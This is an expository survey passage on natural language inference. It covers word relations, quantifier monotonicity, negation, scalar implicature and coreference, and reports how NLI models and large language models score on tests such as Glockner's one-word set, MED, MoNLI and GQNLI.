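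Even "fake" does not always mean that the noun fails to apply. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, note that a fake dollar bill is not a dollar bill, but a fake watch is typically still a watch, because it tells the time. They used human ratings of 798 adjective-noun combinations and added short contexts for 28 of them. A fake crowd counts as a crowd if it is made up of paid actors, but much less so if it is made up of painted dummies. With the context in the prompt, the best models, including Llama 3 70B, did about as well as people, even on phrases that never occurred in a large sample of web text. Without a context, no model reproduced the spread of people's answers for more than 75% of the combinations. Because those answers varied, a single gold label is a poor fit for such phrases, however good the model is.

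Verbs can fit the table too. Sprinting is a way of running, so "Ann sprinted home" entails "Ann ran home", and the reverse is neutral. But many verb inferences depend on what an event requires rather than what kind of event it is. In one pair from *Language Models for Lexical Inference in Context* (2021), "Pyrrhus was beaten by the Romans" entails "Pyrrhus fought the Romans". Being beaten in a war requires fighting, though it isn't a kind of fighting.

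The type of verb also determines what follows from an unfinished action. If Ann was running, then she ran, even if someone interrupted her. If Ann was building a shed, she may never have built one. *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 scored 98% on pairs with verbs like "run" and 2% on pairs where the action has an end point, such as building a shed. The model probably applied one rule, from "was doing" to "did", to every verb. That rule gives the right answer for running, so the 98% is not evidence that the model distinguishes the two types of verb.

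Some inferences between words depend on facts about the world that a dictionary doesn't give. MacCartney and Manning observe, for example, that skiing plausibly excludes sleeping but not talking. Similarly, "Stockholm" behaves like a hyponym of "Sweden" in some sentences but not in others. Someone who lives in Stockholm lives in Sweden, but if Stockholm bans cars from its centre, it doesn't follow that Sweden has done so.

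### The one-word test of 2018

Glockner and colleagues tested whether models trained on SNLI had learned such relations. They took premises from SNLI's training set and made each hypothesis by replacing a single word, or occasionally a short phrase such as "electric guitar". Using a synonym or hypernym was meant to produce an entailment, and using an antonym or exclusive co-hyponym was meant to produce a contradiction. Every new word already occurred in SNLI's training data, so the models faced no unfamiliar vocabulary. They filtered out odd combinations, such as the result of replacing "Jordan" with "Syria" in a sentence about Michael Jordan. Three crowdworkers then checked each pair.

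The resulting 8,193 pairs were easier than SNLI for people, with an estimated human accuracy of 94.1% compared with 87.7% on SNLI, but much harder for the models.

| System | SNLI test | One-word test | Points lost | One-word test after adding MultiNLI to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% | 32.8 | 65.8% |
| Residual-Stacked Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% | 23.8 | 68.2% |
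| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% | 22.3 | 74.9% |
| KIM (ESIM with WordNet relations) | 88.6% | 83.5% | 5.1 | – |
| WordNet lookup alone | – | 85.8% | – | – |

The lookup program only found the changed word, checked its relation to the original in WordNet and returned the corresponding label. It still beat every neural network, and the network with access to WordNet came close to it, so the other three did worse because they lacked word knowledge. Adding MultiNLI's training pairs recovered part of the lost accuracy, an improvement that Glockner and colleagues attribute to the extra data.

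The failures were concentrated in certain classes of word.

| Class | Example | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | Residual-Stacked Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | happy, joyful | 97.5% | 99.7% | 86.1% |
| Colours | red, blue | 85.0% | 96.1% | 87.0% |
| Antonyms | loves, dislikes | 41.6% | 70.4% | 58.2% |
| Numbers | five, seven | 53.5% | 75.5% | 53.1% |
| Countries | Mexico, Peru | 15.2% | 25.4% | 66.2% |
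| Planets | Mars, Venus | 31.7% | 3.3% | 21.7% |
| Ordinals | fifth, 16th | 2.1% | 21.0% | 5.4% |

The high scores on synonyms are misleading because a model that relies on overlap answers entailment whenever two sentences differ by only one word. That answer is right when the new word is a synonym, such as "joyful", but wrong when it is a different planet, such as "Venus". The models had learned the contrasts they saw in training, and captions often mention colours but seldom planets. ESIM was right on 98.5% of the pairs whose two words had appeared at least 100 times in training contradictions, but on only 40.2% of those that had never appeared in one. Similar word representations also lowered accuracy. Decomposable Attention, which kept its representations fixed during training, scored 46.2% on contradictory words with moderately similar representations and 20.2% on those with nearly identical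 ones.

Of the test's pairs, 7,164 are contradictions, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%, more than any system in the first table. Glockner and colleagues warned against using it as a main evaluation set because of this imbalance. Only 47 pairs are neutral, including one in which a couple drinks wine in the premise and champagne in the hypothesis. The test therefore shows that models failed to detect conflicts between words, but provides almost no evidence of whether they could detect a more specific word in the hypothesis.

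### What later models know about words

Larger networks do represent opposition. Diera and Scherp took word pairs from WordNet and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to use a model's internal activity to label each pair as synonym, antonym, hypernym, hyponym or unrelated. Guessing would be right about 20% of the time. At the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe identified 98% of antonyms, 84% of hyponyms, 75% of hypernyms and 74% of synonyms. In Pythia, a much smaller model, it identified 68% of antonyms and 49% of synonyms. Some antonyms may be easy because of their spelling, as with "happy" and "unhappy", but the gain from the smaller model to the larger one is substantial. A probe tests only whether the information is present, and a model may not use that information when judging a sentence.

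Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found that models partly rely on word frequency. General verbs tend to be more common than specific ones. In WordNet, the more general verb of a pair is about three times as frequent on average. For example, "whisper" entails "talk", and "talk" is the more common word. A model can therefore often be right by answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis has the more frequent verb. Cheng and colleagues split a set of verb inferences into those that fit this pattern and those that reverse it, and scored models by how well their confidence separated entailments from non-entailments. Llama 3 70B scored 84.3 on the inferences that fit the pattern and 70.6 on those that reverse it.

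Further training on inference data made smaller models more dependent on the cue. Mistral 7B's score, for example, rose from 65.3 to 83.6 on pairs that fit the cue, but only from 57.2 to 58.8 on the rest. MultiNLI has a slight version of the same pattern, with more frequent verbs in the hypotheses of entailed pairs and less frequent verbs in those of other pairs. The pairs that don't fit the cue may also be harder in themselves, since an inference to a rarer verb is less likely to be a simple generalisation. That could explain part of the original gap, but it hardly explains why training raised one score by 18 points and the other by less than two.

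Models also make errors when a word is replaced in both sentences in a way that keeps the label the same. In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) found that verbs gave models the most trouble. Some opposites are also difficult because they change the order of the things compared. For example, "Ann is older than Ben" makes the same claim as "Ben is younger than Ann". *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 31 relations of this kind in ordering problems, including some with invented words such as "zorbic". GPT-5 scored 90.5% on equivalent versions of the problems with "before" and "after" under one test protocol and 82.8% under another. Some errors may have other causes, since ordering problems require more than word knowledge.

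If models lack word knowledge or fail to apply it, one remedy is to put it in the prompt. Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2026), in *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, did this with ConceptNet, a public network of relations between concepts. Their program picks out the nouns and verbs of both sentences, with their modifiers, and sorts the relations between them into four groups:

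1. the hypothesis has an equivalent or more general term;
2. the two terms oppose or exclude each other;
3. the hypothesis has a more specific term;
4. the term in the hypothesis has no known relation to the premise.

The model labels each pair of sentences four times, each time using one group of relations, and a decision tree trained on labelled examples combines the four answers into one. On SNLI, this raised Llama 3.1's score from 63.1% to 74.7% and Gemma 2's from 73.6% to 78.9%. Phi-3 medium, which started at 87.4%, did not measurably improve, and neither did four of the six models on RTE. All six models date from 2024 and are small by current standards.

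The added word knowledge probably accounts for only part of the improvement. Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez found that a simple majority vote over the four answers was no better than asking the model once. On the GLUE diagnostic examples, putting all the grouped relations into one prompt raised Llama 3.2 from 60.0% to 61.5%, and the decision tree brought it to 63.5%. The tree can learn to correct a model's biases, such as answering "entailment" too often, without any knowledge of words. ConceptNet also contains errors. In the paper's worked example, it lists a long-sleeved white shirt as a kind of T-shirt.

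### A narrower word in a summary

Reverse entailment is easy to overlook in ordinary writing because the new word fits the topic and nothing in the source conflicts with it. Suppose a newspaper prints "Tenants contacted the council after rents rose. Officials are reviewing the complaints." A summary reads "Tenants called the council after rents soared. Officials are investigating the complaints." The sentences have the same structure and most of the same words, and a reader who saw only the summary would roughly understand what happened.

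But "soar" is a hyponym of "rise", and rents that rose may have risen by only 2%. The summary therefore makes a stronger claim than the newspaper did, and the correct label is neutral. "Called" is also more specific than "contacted", since the tenants may have written to the council instead. A model that relied on word frequency might catch "soared", which is rarer than "rose", but frequency would mislead it about "called", which is more common than "contacted".

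Careful readers could disagree about the last change. Some would treat reviewing complaints and investigating them as the same activity, while others would take "investigating" to mean that officials suspect wrongdoing, so a vote among annotators could favor either reading.

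## Quantification and negation: how much is being claimed

Replacing "dog" with "poodle" usually makes a sentence claim more, but in "Every dog barked" it makes the sentence claim less, because if every dog barked, then every poodle did. The difference comes from "every", which is a quantifier, a word or phrase that expresses how many or how much. "Not" can reverse an inference in the same way.

### Quantifiers as relations between sets

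A noun such as "dog" picks out a set of things, and so does a verb such as "barked", but "every" doesn't pick out anything by itself. Cui, Hershcovich and Søgaard (2022), in *Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks*, use a theory from logic in which quantifiers are relations between two sets. In "Every dog barked", *A* is the set of dogs, *B* is the set of things that barked, and the sentence is true if all of *A* lies inside *B*. In the table, *n*(*X*) is the number of things in *X*, and *A* \ *B* is the set of things in *A* but not in *B*.

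| Quantifier | Condition for truth | Noun position (*A*) | Verb position (*B*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| every | *A* ⊆ *B* | downward | upward |
| some | *A* ∩ *B* ≠ ∅ | upward | upward |
| no | *A* ∩ *B* = ∅ | downward | downward |
| most | *n*(*A* ∩ *B*) > *n*(*A* \ *B*) | non-monotone | upward |
| exactly three | *n*(*A* ∩ *B*) = 3 | non-monotone | non-monotone |

The last two columns give the monotonicity of each position, as listed in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019). Replacing a term with a more general one preserves truth in an upward position, while replacing it with a more specific one does so in a downward position. Neither replacement is guaranteed to preserve truth in a non-monotone position.

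"Most" is non-monotone in its noun position, so neither "most dogs barked" nor "most poodles barked" entails the other. Suppose three of ten dogs are poodles. If only the other seven barked, then most dogs barked but no poodle did. If only the three poodles barked, then most poodles barked but most dogs didn't. The verb position is upward monotone, so "most dogs barked loudly" entails "most dogs barked".

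Some quantifiers have more than one possible truth condition. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) defines "few" as fewer than some number that depends on the context, while Cui and colleagues define it as less than half. The choice affects which inferences are valid. If "few dogs barked" means that fewer than five dogs barked, then fewer than five poodles barked, so the noun position is downward, which is how Yanaka and colleagues classify it. If it means that less than half of the dogs barked, those that did could include every poodle, and the inference from dogs to poodles fails. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) notes a similar ambiguity in "many" and a dispute among semanticists about "only". For these words, a test's gold labels depend partly on the theory its makers chose.

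Downward positions also occur after "not", "without", "if", "rarely", "deny" and "lack of". For example, "Tom hardly ever listens to music" entails "Tom hardly ever listens to rock 'n' roll". The words "any" and "ever" help identify these positions because they are mostly limited to them. "Mary didn't ever write" is fine, but "Mary ever wrote" is not. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) found that language models use a general notion of monotonicity to predict where such words can appear. Models therefore learn something about direction from ordinary text before they are trained on any inference pairs.

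### The natural-logic procedure

MacCartney and Manning used their seven word relations in a procedure called natural logic, which compares two sentences without translating them into formulas.

1. Align the sentences, and treat the hypothesis as the result of a series of edits to the premise. Each edit replaces, adds or deletes a word or phrase.
2. Find the lexical relation for each edit. Replacing "dog" with "poodle" gives reverse entailment, for example, and deleting "loudly" gives forward entailment.
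3. Project each relation through its context. An upward position leaves forward and reverse entailment as they are, a downward position swaps them, and a non-monotone position turns both into independence.
4. Join the projected relations, in order, into a single relation between the premise and the hypothesis.

With only one edit, there is nothing to join.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Position of "dog" | Projected relation | Label |
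|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every dog barked. | Every poodle barked. | downward | forward entailment | entailment |
| Some dogs barked. | Some poodles barked. | upward | reverse entailment | neutral |
| Most dogs barked. | Most poodles barked. | non-monotone | independence | neutral |

The other relations need their own rules. "Cat" and "dog" exclude each other, but "Some cats slept" and "Some dogs slept" can both be true, so "some" turns exclusion into independence. The full procedure stores a table for each quantifier that lists the output for each of the seven relations.

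Bowman (2013), in *Can recursive neural tensor networks learn logical reasoning?*, turns "No animals bark" into "Some dogs bark" in two edits. Replacing "no" with "some" gives negation, since exactly one of "No animals bark" and "Some animals bark" is true. Replacing "animals" with "dogs" under "some" gives reverse entailment. These two relations join to give alternation: the first and last sentences can't both be true but could both be false (if only seals barked, for instance), so the pair is labeled contradiction.

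Joining two relations, such as two exclusions, doesn't always determine how the first word relates to the last. "Cat" excludes "dog", and "dog" excludes both "Siamese" and "horse", but a cat can be a Siamese and can't be a horse. In such cases the procedure defaults to independence, even if the right answer is obvious to a reader.

If one downward context lies inside another, the two reversals cancel out. "Not all new workers joined for a dinner" entails "Not all workers joined for a dinner", because "not" reverses the effect of "all". Judging such entailments requires knowing each word's scope, the part of the sentence it applies to. "Every dog didn't bark" can mean that no dog barked or that at least one stayed silent. It entails that the poodles were silent only on the first reading.

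### Implicature and existential import

By the definition in the table, "Some dogs barked" is true even if all of them did. Most listeners would still conclude that some did not. This conclusion is a scalar implicature. Like the earlier suggestion that some students hadn't passed their exam, it depends on the speaker's choice of "some" over "all". Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, point out that a speaker can take back an implicature without contradiction: "Jo ate some of the cake. In fact, Jo ate all of it." Taking back an entailment does produce a contradiction, as in "Jo ate all of the cake. In fact, Jo ate none of it."

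The IMPPRES test set has more than 25,000 pairs generated from templates. Each scalar implicature pair has two labels, one based on the literal meaning and one that includes the implicature. The table shows four cases about how much of the cake Jo ate.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Literal label | Label with the implicature |
|---|---|---|---|
| some | not all | neutral | entailment |
| some | all | neutral | contradiction |
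| all | some | entailment | contradiction |
| none | not all | entailment | contradiction |

The step from "all" to "some" also depends on whether "all" or "every" has existential import, meaning that it implies there is at least one thing of the kind described. The set definition doesn't require this, because an empty set lies inside every set. "Every passenger who missed the connection received a refund" can describe an airline's policy on a day when nobody missed the connection, and then it doesn't follow that some passenger received a refund. "No passenger who missed the connection received a refund" is also true on that day, so "every" and "no" don't contradict each other in this case.

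Tests of logical inference usually exclude empty sets. In Bowman's data, "all" entails "some", and *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning* (Bertolazzi, Vargas Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) allows only non-empty sets. The step from "all" to "some" is still an entailment rather than an implicature, because it holds for any set with members, whatever the speaker chose to say or leave unsaid.

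People asked directly about "some" tend to read it as "not all". In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026), human participants recognised every implicature of this type. Other scales produce weaker implicatures, and *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that "warm" suggests "not hot" less reliably.

MultiNLI's annotators probably read "some" in the same way, since their instructions told them to use what they knew about the world. They probably also assumed that the things a sentence mentions exist. But the corpus contains little direct evidence. Three specialists in semantics checked 200 of its development pairs for Jeretič and colleagues. Only three pairs involved an implicature according to at least two of the specialists, and none of the three depended on a scale such as "some" and "all".

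### Numerals and generic sentences

"Three dogs barked" can mean at least three or exactly three. If the premise is "Five dogs barked", this hypothesis is an entailment on the first reading and a contradiction on the second. Both readings are common. Someone with five chairs can truthfully say yes when a neighbour asks whether they have three to lend, but a newspaper that reports three injuries when there were five has made a mistake. Glockner and colleagues counted different numbers as contradictions in their one-word test, which fits the second reading and the assumption that both sentences describe the same event. On IMPPRES, the predictions of a BERT model trained on MultiNLI did not consistently match either reading.

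Models can also misclassify pairs that compare a quantity with a number. In a pair that Cui and colleagues quote from a Spanish translation of MultiNLI, the premise is that more than three people were injured in a crash, and the hypothesis is that four people were involved. The classifier chose entailment, but the gold label is neutral, since five people could have been injured and others could have been involved without being hurt.

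"Birds fly" has no quantifier. It is a generic sentence, which makes a claim about a kind of thing and tolerates exceptions such as penguins. Adding an unspoken "most" doesn't capture the meaning. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "Canadians are right-handed", which is false even though most Canadians are. Generics don't state a condition on sets, so natural logic has no basis for projecting entailments through them. Bowman left them out of his data for this reason.

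The generic "Birds fly" does not entail "All birds fly". Whether it entails "Tom's bird can fly" depends on the standard of inference. A typical reader would accept that conclusion until they learned that Tom's bird was a penguin, so the inference is reasonable under textual entailment but not under strict logic. Generics also make it easy to overstate a source, as when a summary turns "Some painkillers cause drowsiness" into "Painkillers cause drowsiness".

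In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) quotes a MultiNLI pair that shows how differently people read such sentences. The premise is "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful", and the hypothesis is that some of them are very unhelpful. Of 100 annotators, 25 chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction. Some may have taken "can be" as a hint that not every office is helpful, and others may have read the premise as praise for the offices in general.

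The pair is not typical of the corpus, because it comes from ChaosNLI, a collection of items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. Choi tested whether negation, quantifiers and monotonicity explain how much people disagree across 3,113 of these items. They accounted for only a few percent of the variation in disagreement.

### Testing the direction of inference

A research project on computational semantics produced an early test set, FraCaS, in 1994. Its 346 handwritten problems cover a wide range of phenomena, but Yanaka and colleagues found only 37 single-premise problems that they could use to test monotonicity. They built a larger set, the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED), with 5,382 pairs.

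For most of MED, crowdworkers saw a sentence with one phrase underlined and made that phrase more specific. The expected label was entailment if the phrase was in a downward position and non-entailment if it was in an upward one. Three workers then judged each new pair, and the researchers kept a pair only if all three agreed with the expected label. They created more pairs by swapping the two sentences in suitable ones, and added 1,314 pairs from linguistics publications and older tests.

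The judgements they discarded are also informative. All three workers agreed with the expected label on 28% of the downward pairs but 15% of the upward ones. In an upward pair, the hypothesis adds a detail that the premise doesn't support. For example, the premise is that a cat is on a chair, and the hypothesis is that it is sleeping there. Workers could also reject a pair as unnatural, so they misjudged the inference less often than these figures suggest, but some of them probably accepted plausible details as entailed.

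BERT's accuracy depended heavily on direction.

| Training data for BERT | Upward | Downward | Non-monotone | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 82.7% | 22.8% | 52.7% | 44.7% |
| MultiNLI and HELP | 76.0% | 70.3% | 59.9% | 71.6% |

MED has two labels, so random guessing would score about 50%. A score of 22.8% means the model was using a rule that gives the wrong answer in downward positions. The rule was most likely the shortcut that Wang and colleagues found in their GLUE classifiers, which took a more general term as a sign of entailment. This shortcut is often right elsewhere. In one collection of verb inferences that Cheng and colleagues examined, the hypothesis had the more general term in 92 of 157 entailed pairs and 56 of the 157 other pairs.

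MultiNLI has few examples that would teach a model anything else. Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward inferences in its training set. About 1,700 pairs have "no" or "never" in both sentences, but in most of them the label doesn't depend on reversing a relation between words. One likely reason downward inferences are so rare is that people seldom write them. "I saw a dog" strictly entails "I saw a dog or a small cat with green eyes", but people wouldn't normally draw that conclusion unless the cat had already been mentioned.

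The second row of the table adds HELP, a set of 36,000 automatically generated pairs introduced by Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019). Adding it tripled accuracy on downward inferences, but the model still did not handle scope correctly. On problems where two downward contexts cancel out, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 28.7%, as if the model had learned to reverse the relation once and stop. Accuracy on downward inferences with "or" fell from 80.4% to 40.6%. BERT trained on MultiNLI also gave the same answers when the researchers swapped "few" and "a few".

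In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) isolated the effect of "not". They built MoNLI, a set of 2,678 sentence pairs, by replacing one noun in an SNLI sentence with a more general or more specific one. In 1,202 pairs, the noun is in the scope of "not". For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", and the reverse is neutral. All the replacement words occur in SNLI's training data.

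| Model trained on SNLI | Pairs without "not" | Pairs with "not" | Pairs with "not", after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 64.6% | 22.9% | 95.5% |
| ESIM | 86.6% | 39.4% | 96.2% |
| BERT | 94.4% | 2.2% | 90.0% |

BERT's answers reflected how the nouns were related, but they were almost exactly the answers it would have given without "not". Adding MultiNLI to its training barely changed the results, even though about 18,000 MultiNLI pairs have negation in both sentences. Further training on some of the negated pairs largely fixed the problem. The final column gives results for pairs whose nouns were not in that training. Only BERT kept its accuracy on SNLI afterwards, at 90.5%, while ESIM's fell from 87.9% to 56.9%.

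A simple rule solves all of MoNLI. The answer is the relation between the two nouns, reversed if the sentence contains "not". Geiger and colleagues tested whether BERT had learned this rule by changing the model's internal activity and checking whether the effect on its answers matched the rule. It did on large subsets of MoNLI. But the rule depends only on whether "not" is present, so a model can succeed on MoNLI without working out the scope of negation.

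A later test, ScoNe-NLI, includes sentences in which the negation doesn't apply to the changed word. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) reports that RoBERTa-large scored between 97.5% and 100% on each of the test's six parts after training on similar examples. An encoder can therefore learn to identify whether a negation applies to the changed word, at least in sentences built like its training examples.

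### What a fair training set must contain

A model can fail a test because it cannot learn a pattern or because its training data never showed the pattern. In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to separate the two explanations. They treat a sentence's meaning as a series of steps, each combining the results of earlier ones. A training set is fair if it shows what every step produces for every input it can receive. If no training pair combined "no" with a more specific noun, for instance, the data would fit both a rule that reverses the relation and one that doesn't, and a model would have no basis for choosing between them.

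Geiger and colleagues built an artificial language with sentences like "Every tall kid happily kicks every rock", using the quantifiers "every", "not every", "some" and "no", with optional modifiers and negation. Different nouns and verbs were always unrelated in meaning, so a model only had to learn the logic. More than 10²⁶ sentence pairs are possible, but 500,000 were enough for a fair training set. A simple program that memorised how each step behaved learned the task perfectly from that set.

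Four standard neural network designs scored between 47% and 54% on new pairs, where chance was 33%. Two networks designed to compare the sentences phrase by phrase, following their grammar, reached 80% and 90%. All the networks had also been trained on the correct relations between the smaller phrases. Without this extra training, every model failed, but the test was then no longer fair by the study's definition.

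Geiger and colleagues blamed the standard models' designs. Three of the four models reduced each sentence to a single list of numbers before comparing the sentences. The experiment didn't include BERT. Its later success on MoNLI suggests that a similar encoder can learn to reverse a relation, although replacing one noun in a sentence that contains one "not" is a much easier task.

By this standard, MultiNLI does not fairly prepare a model for MED. Its 77 downward inferences are too few to show how each quantifier interacts with each word relation, so BERT's 22.8% reflects the limits of the corpus more than what the model could learn. But that doesn't make a classifier trained on MultiNLI any more reliable on sentences with "every" or "without".

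Varied training examples don't guarantee that a model will learn a general rule, either. *Probing Linguistic Systematicity* (Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell, 2020) tested models on familiar quantifiers combined with new nouns and verbs. An English speaker can tell that "All Jabberwocks flug" contradicts "Some Jabberwocks don't flug" without knowing what a Jabberwock is. Some models had high overall accuracy but treated words like "all" and "some" inconsistently when the other words were new.

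### Quantifiers in MultiNLI and in GQNLI

Cui and colleagues found a quantifier in 7.9% of the hypotheses in MultiNLI's matched development set. Numerals, "all" and "some" made up about nine tenths of these. Williams and colleagues had tagged 63% of pairs as containing a quantifier, but they searched both sentences for words on a list, while Cui and colleagues looked for particular grammatical patterns in the hypothesis alone.

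"Most" appeared in only 35 hypotheses in the matched half. RoBERTa labelled 77% of those pairs correctly, compared with 89.5% of all matched pairs. With so few examples, the margin of error is about 14 points either way. On the mismatched half, the gap was only two points (87.2% against 89.4%). The corpus therefore can't show whether a model handles "most" correctly.

The researchers' own test, GQNLI, has 30 premises and 300 hypotheses in simple language, many of which combine quantifiers with each other or with negation. In one premise, there are six dogs, and three brown dogs, a black dog and a white dog are running. The hypothesis is that one dog sits. To label the pair, a model has to recognize that the premise states what only five of the six dogs are doing.

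The best model, a version of DeBERTa trained on several inference collections, scored 48%, while the same type of model trained on MultiNLI alone scored 34.7%, which is close to guessing. These scores somewhat understate the models' ability, because the researchers chose hypotheses that were difficult for a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI, and similar models tend to make similar mistakes. A test that changes the colours in an item depends less on how hard the items are. One premise describes six children, two thirds in red tops and one third in green. A DeBERTa model correctly labelled this as contradicting the claim that 80% to 90% of them are not wearing red. When the researchers changed the colours to beige and cyan, the model got the answer wrong, although the arithmetic was the same.

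### Current language models

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested GPT-4o and o3-mini on syllogisms, arguments built from sentences like "All *a* are *b*", "No *a* are *b*" and "Some *a* are not *b*". They used invented nouns so that knowledge of the world couldn't help. Given a list of premises and a conclusion, each model had to pick the smallest set of premises that proved the conclusion. Small Qwen 2.5 models, with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, did better than GPT-4o and o3-mini after special training on the task. The larger models could also lose points by including a premise they didn't need, so their lower scores don't show that they misunderstood "all" or "no". GPT-4o and o3-mini are well behind the best models of late 2026.

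Negation still causes errors outside inference tests. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a 2026 audit of ethical decisions in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and every time under compound negation. It also cites work from 2023 in which larger models were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and sometimes less sensitive, unless they had been trained to follow instructions.

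Models have long tended to read "some" as "some but not all". On the IMPPRES pairs with "some" and "all", BERT trained on MultiNLI gave the label that includes the implicature 55% of the time and the literal label 36% of the time. MultiNLI has almost no such pairs, so Jeretič and colleagues suggest that BERT learned this reading from its pretraining text. For most other scales, the model hadn't learned the words' meanings well enough to test whether it drew implicatures. For example, it treated "or" and "and" as synonyms.

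In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Gemma 3 27B recognised every implicature from "some" to "not all", as people did. But Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B also got every item right without seeing the sentence meant to suggest the conclusion. A perfect score on these items is therefore weak evidence that a model has interpreted what the speaker said.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, often move toward the literal meaning as they reason for longer. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, gave models sentences such as "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker believed that not all boys play, varying only how much the models reasoned. In 30 of 40 open models, more reasoning made at least one of two readings less common, "not all" for "some" or "not both" for "or". With GPT-5, the share of "not all"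 answers was 20.6 percentage points lower at high effort than at minimal effort. Two versions of DeepSeek-V4 moved the other way, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6 on yes-or-no questions, though not when it had three options.

Whether more thinking improves this kind of inference therefore depends on the standard, since a literal answer is correct under strict logic but departs from the looser standard of textual entailment. The effect can also reverse within a single model as it thinks longer. Compared with no thinking, Qwen3-8B chose "not all" 37 points more often when Kou and colleagues stopped it after 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, but 28 points less often when they let it finish.

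## Coreference: whether two sentences are about the same thing

"No dogs barked" contradicts "Some dogs barked" only if both sentences are about the same dogs on the same occasion. Readers usually assume this without noticing. Two expressions corefer when they refer to the same person, thing or event. Coreference raises two problems in NLI.

If the premise is "The mayor thanked the nurse because she had stayed all night" and the hypothesis is "The nurse went home at midnight", the reader has to work out that "she" is the nurse and not the mayor. The reader also has to decide whether the hypothesis is about the same nurse and the same night. The label is contradiction if it is and neutral if it isn't, because a different nurse could have gone home at midnight, or the same nurse could have done so on a different night. A program can therefore resolve the pronoun correctly and still get the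 label wrong.

### One sinking or two

Bowman and colleagues give two pairs whose labels depend on what the reader assumes about reference across the pair.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label with coreference | Label without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean. | A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean. | contradiction | neutral |
| A tourist visited New York. | A tourist visited the city. | entailment | neutral |

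Taken separately, each boat sentence claims only that some boat sank in the ocean it names:

∃*x* (Boat(*x*) ∧ SankIn(*x*, Pacific)) and ∃*y* (Boat(*y*) ∧ SankIn(*y*, Atlantic)).

Both can be true if *x* and *y* are different boats. They don't quite contradict each other even if *x* = *y*, since salvagers could raise a boat that later sinks in the other ocean. To find a contradiction, the reader has to assume that both sentences report the same sinking, which is event coreference. The tourist pair needs only entity coreference. If "the city" is New York, the premise entails the hypothesis. If "the city" could be Chicago, the premise doesn't establish that a tourist went there.

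A corpus with one correct label per pair needs a consistent policy on whether to assume that both sentences describe the same event, and Bowman and colleagues point out that either policy causes problems. Without the assumption, contradictions between ordinary reports nearly disappear. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" would still contradict a general claim such as "No boat has ever sunk in the Pacific", but not another report of a sinking. With the assumption, any two sentences that cannot describe the same event contradict each other. In their example, one sentence is about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court, and in the other the speaker reports eating a sandwich for lunch. These cannot be the same event, so under a strict application of the policy the pair is a contradiction, although almost anyone would label it neutral.

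In *Finding Contradictions in Text* (2008), Marie-Catherine de Marneffe, Anna Rafferty and Christopher Manning held that annotators need to assume coreference to agree with each other. That is a good reason to adopt the assumption when building a corpus, but the sentences in a particular pair may still be about different things. The origin of the texts often settles the question. A summary is about the events in its source, so it is wrong if it puts the sinking in a different ocean, but two reports from a newspaper's archive may well be about two boats. Annotators who see only two isolated sentences don't know where they came from.

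### From photographs to government reports

Because SNLI used image captions, both sentences described one scene from the same perspective, and workers had reason to assume a single event. If the premise was about a dog lying in the grass, a worker could assume that the dog was the most prominent thing in the photo and very likely the only dog, so "The dog is swimming" was a safe contradiction. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg described the same-event assumption as part of SNLI's guidelines, but the main instructions only asked for true and false descriptions of the photo. Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, trace the assumption to the captioning set-up rather than to a written rule.

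MultiNLI's sentences were not tied to photographs, as SNLI's were, but its annotators agreed almost as often. This surprised Williams and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could write coreference rules that untrained annotators would easily understand. In their prompt for non-fiction, they simply asked for sentences about "the situation or event in the line". They concluded that the annotators shared a single definition of the task.

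The result is less surprising because workers wrote each hypothesis in response to a premise. The people who checked the labels therefore rarely saw two sentences about different events, and probably never saw anything like the Ginsburg and sandwich pair. The agreement rate also averages over many pairs in which nobody would question the reference, so it could be high even if annotators were badly divided on the rest.

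### Pairs that divide annotators

In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) examined 450 of the disputed MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI, each labeled by 100 people. They sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories and found that coreference played a part in 75 pairs. Only 11 of these had a label that at least 80 people chose. They attribute such cases to a gap in the guidelines: the task assumes that the two sentences share entities and events, but it isn't always clear which ones.

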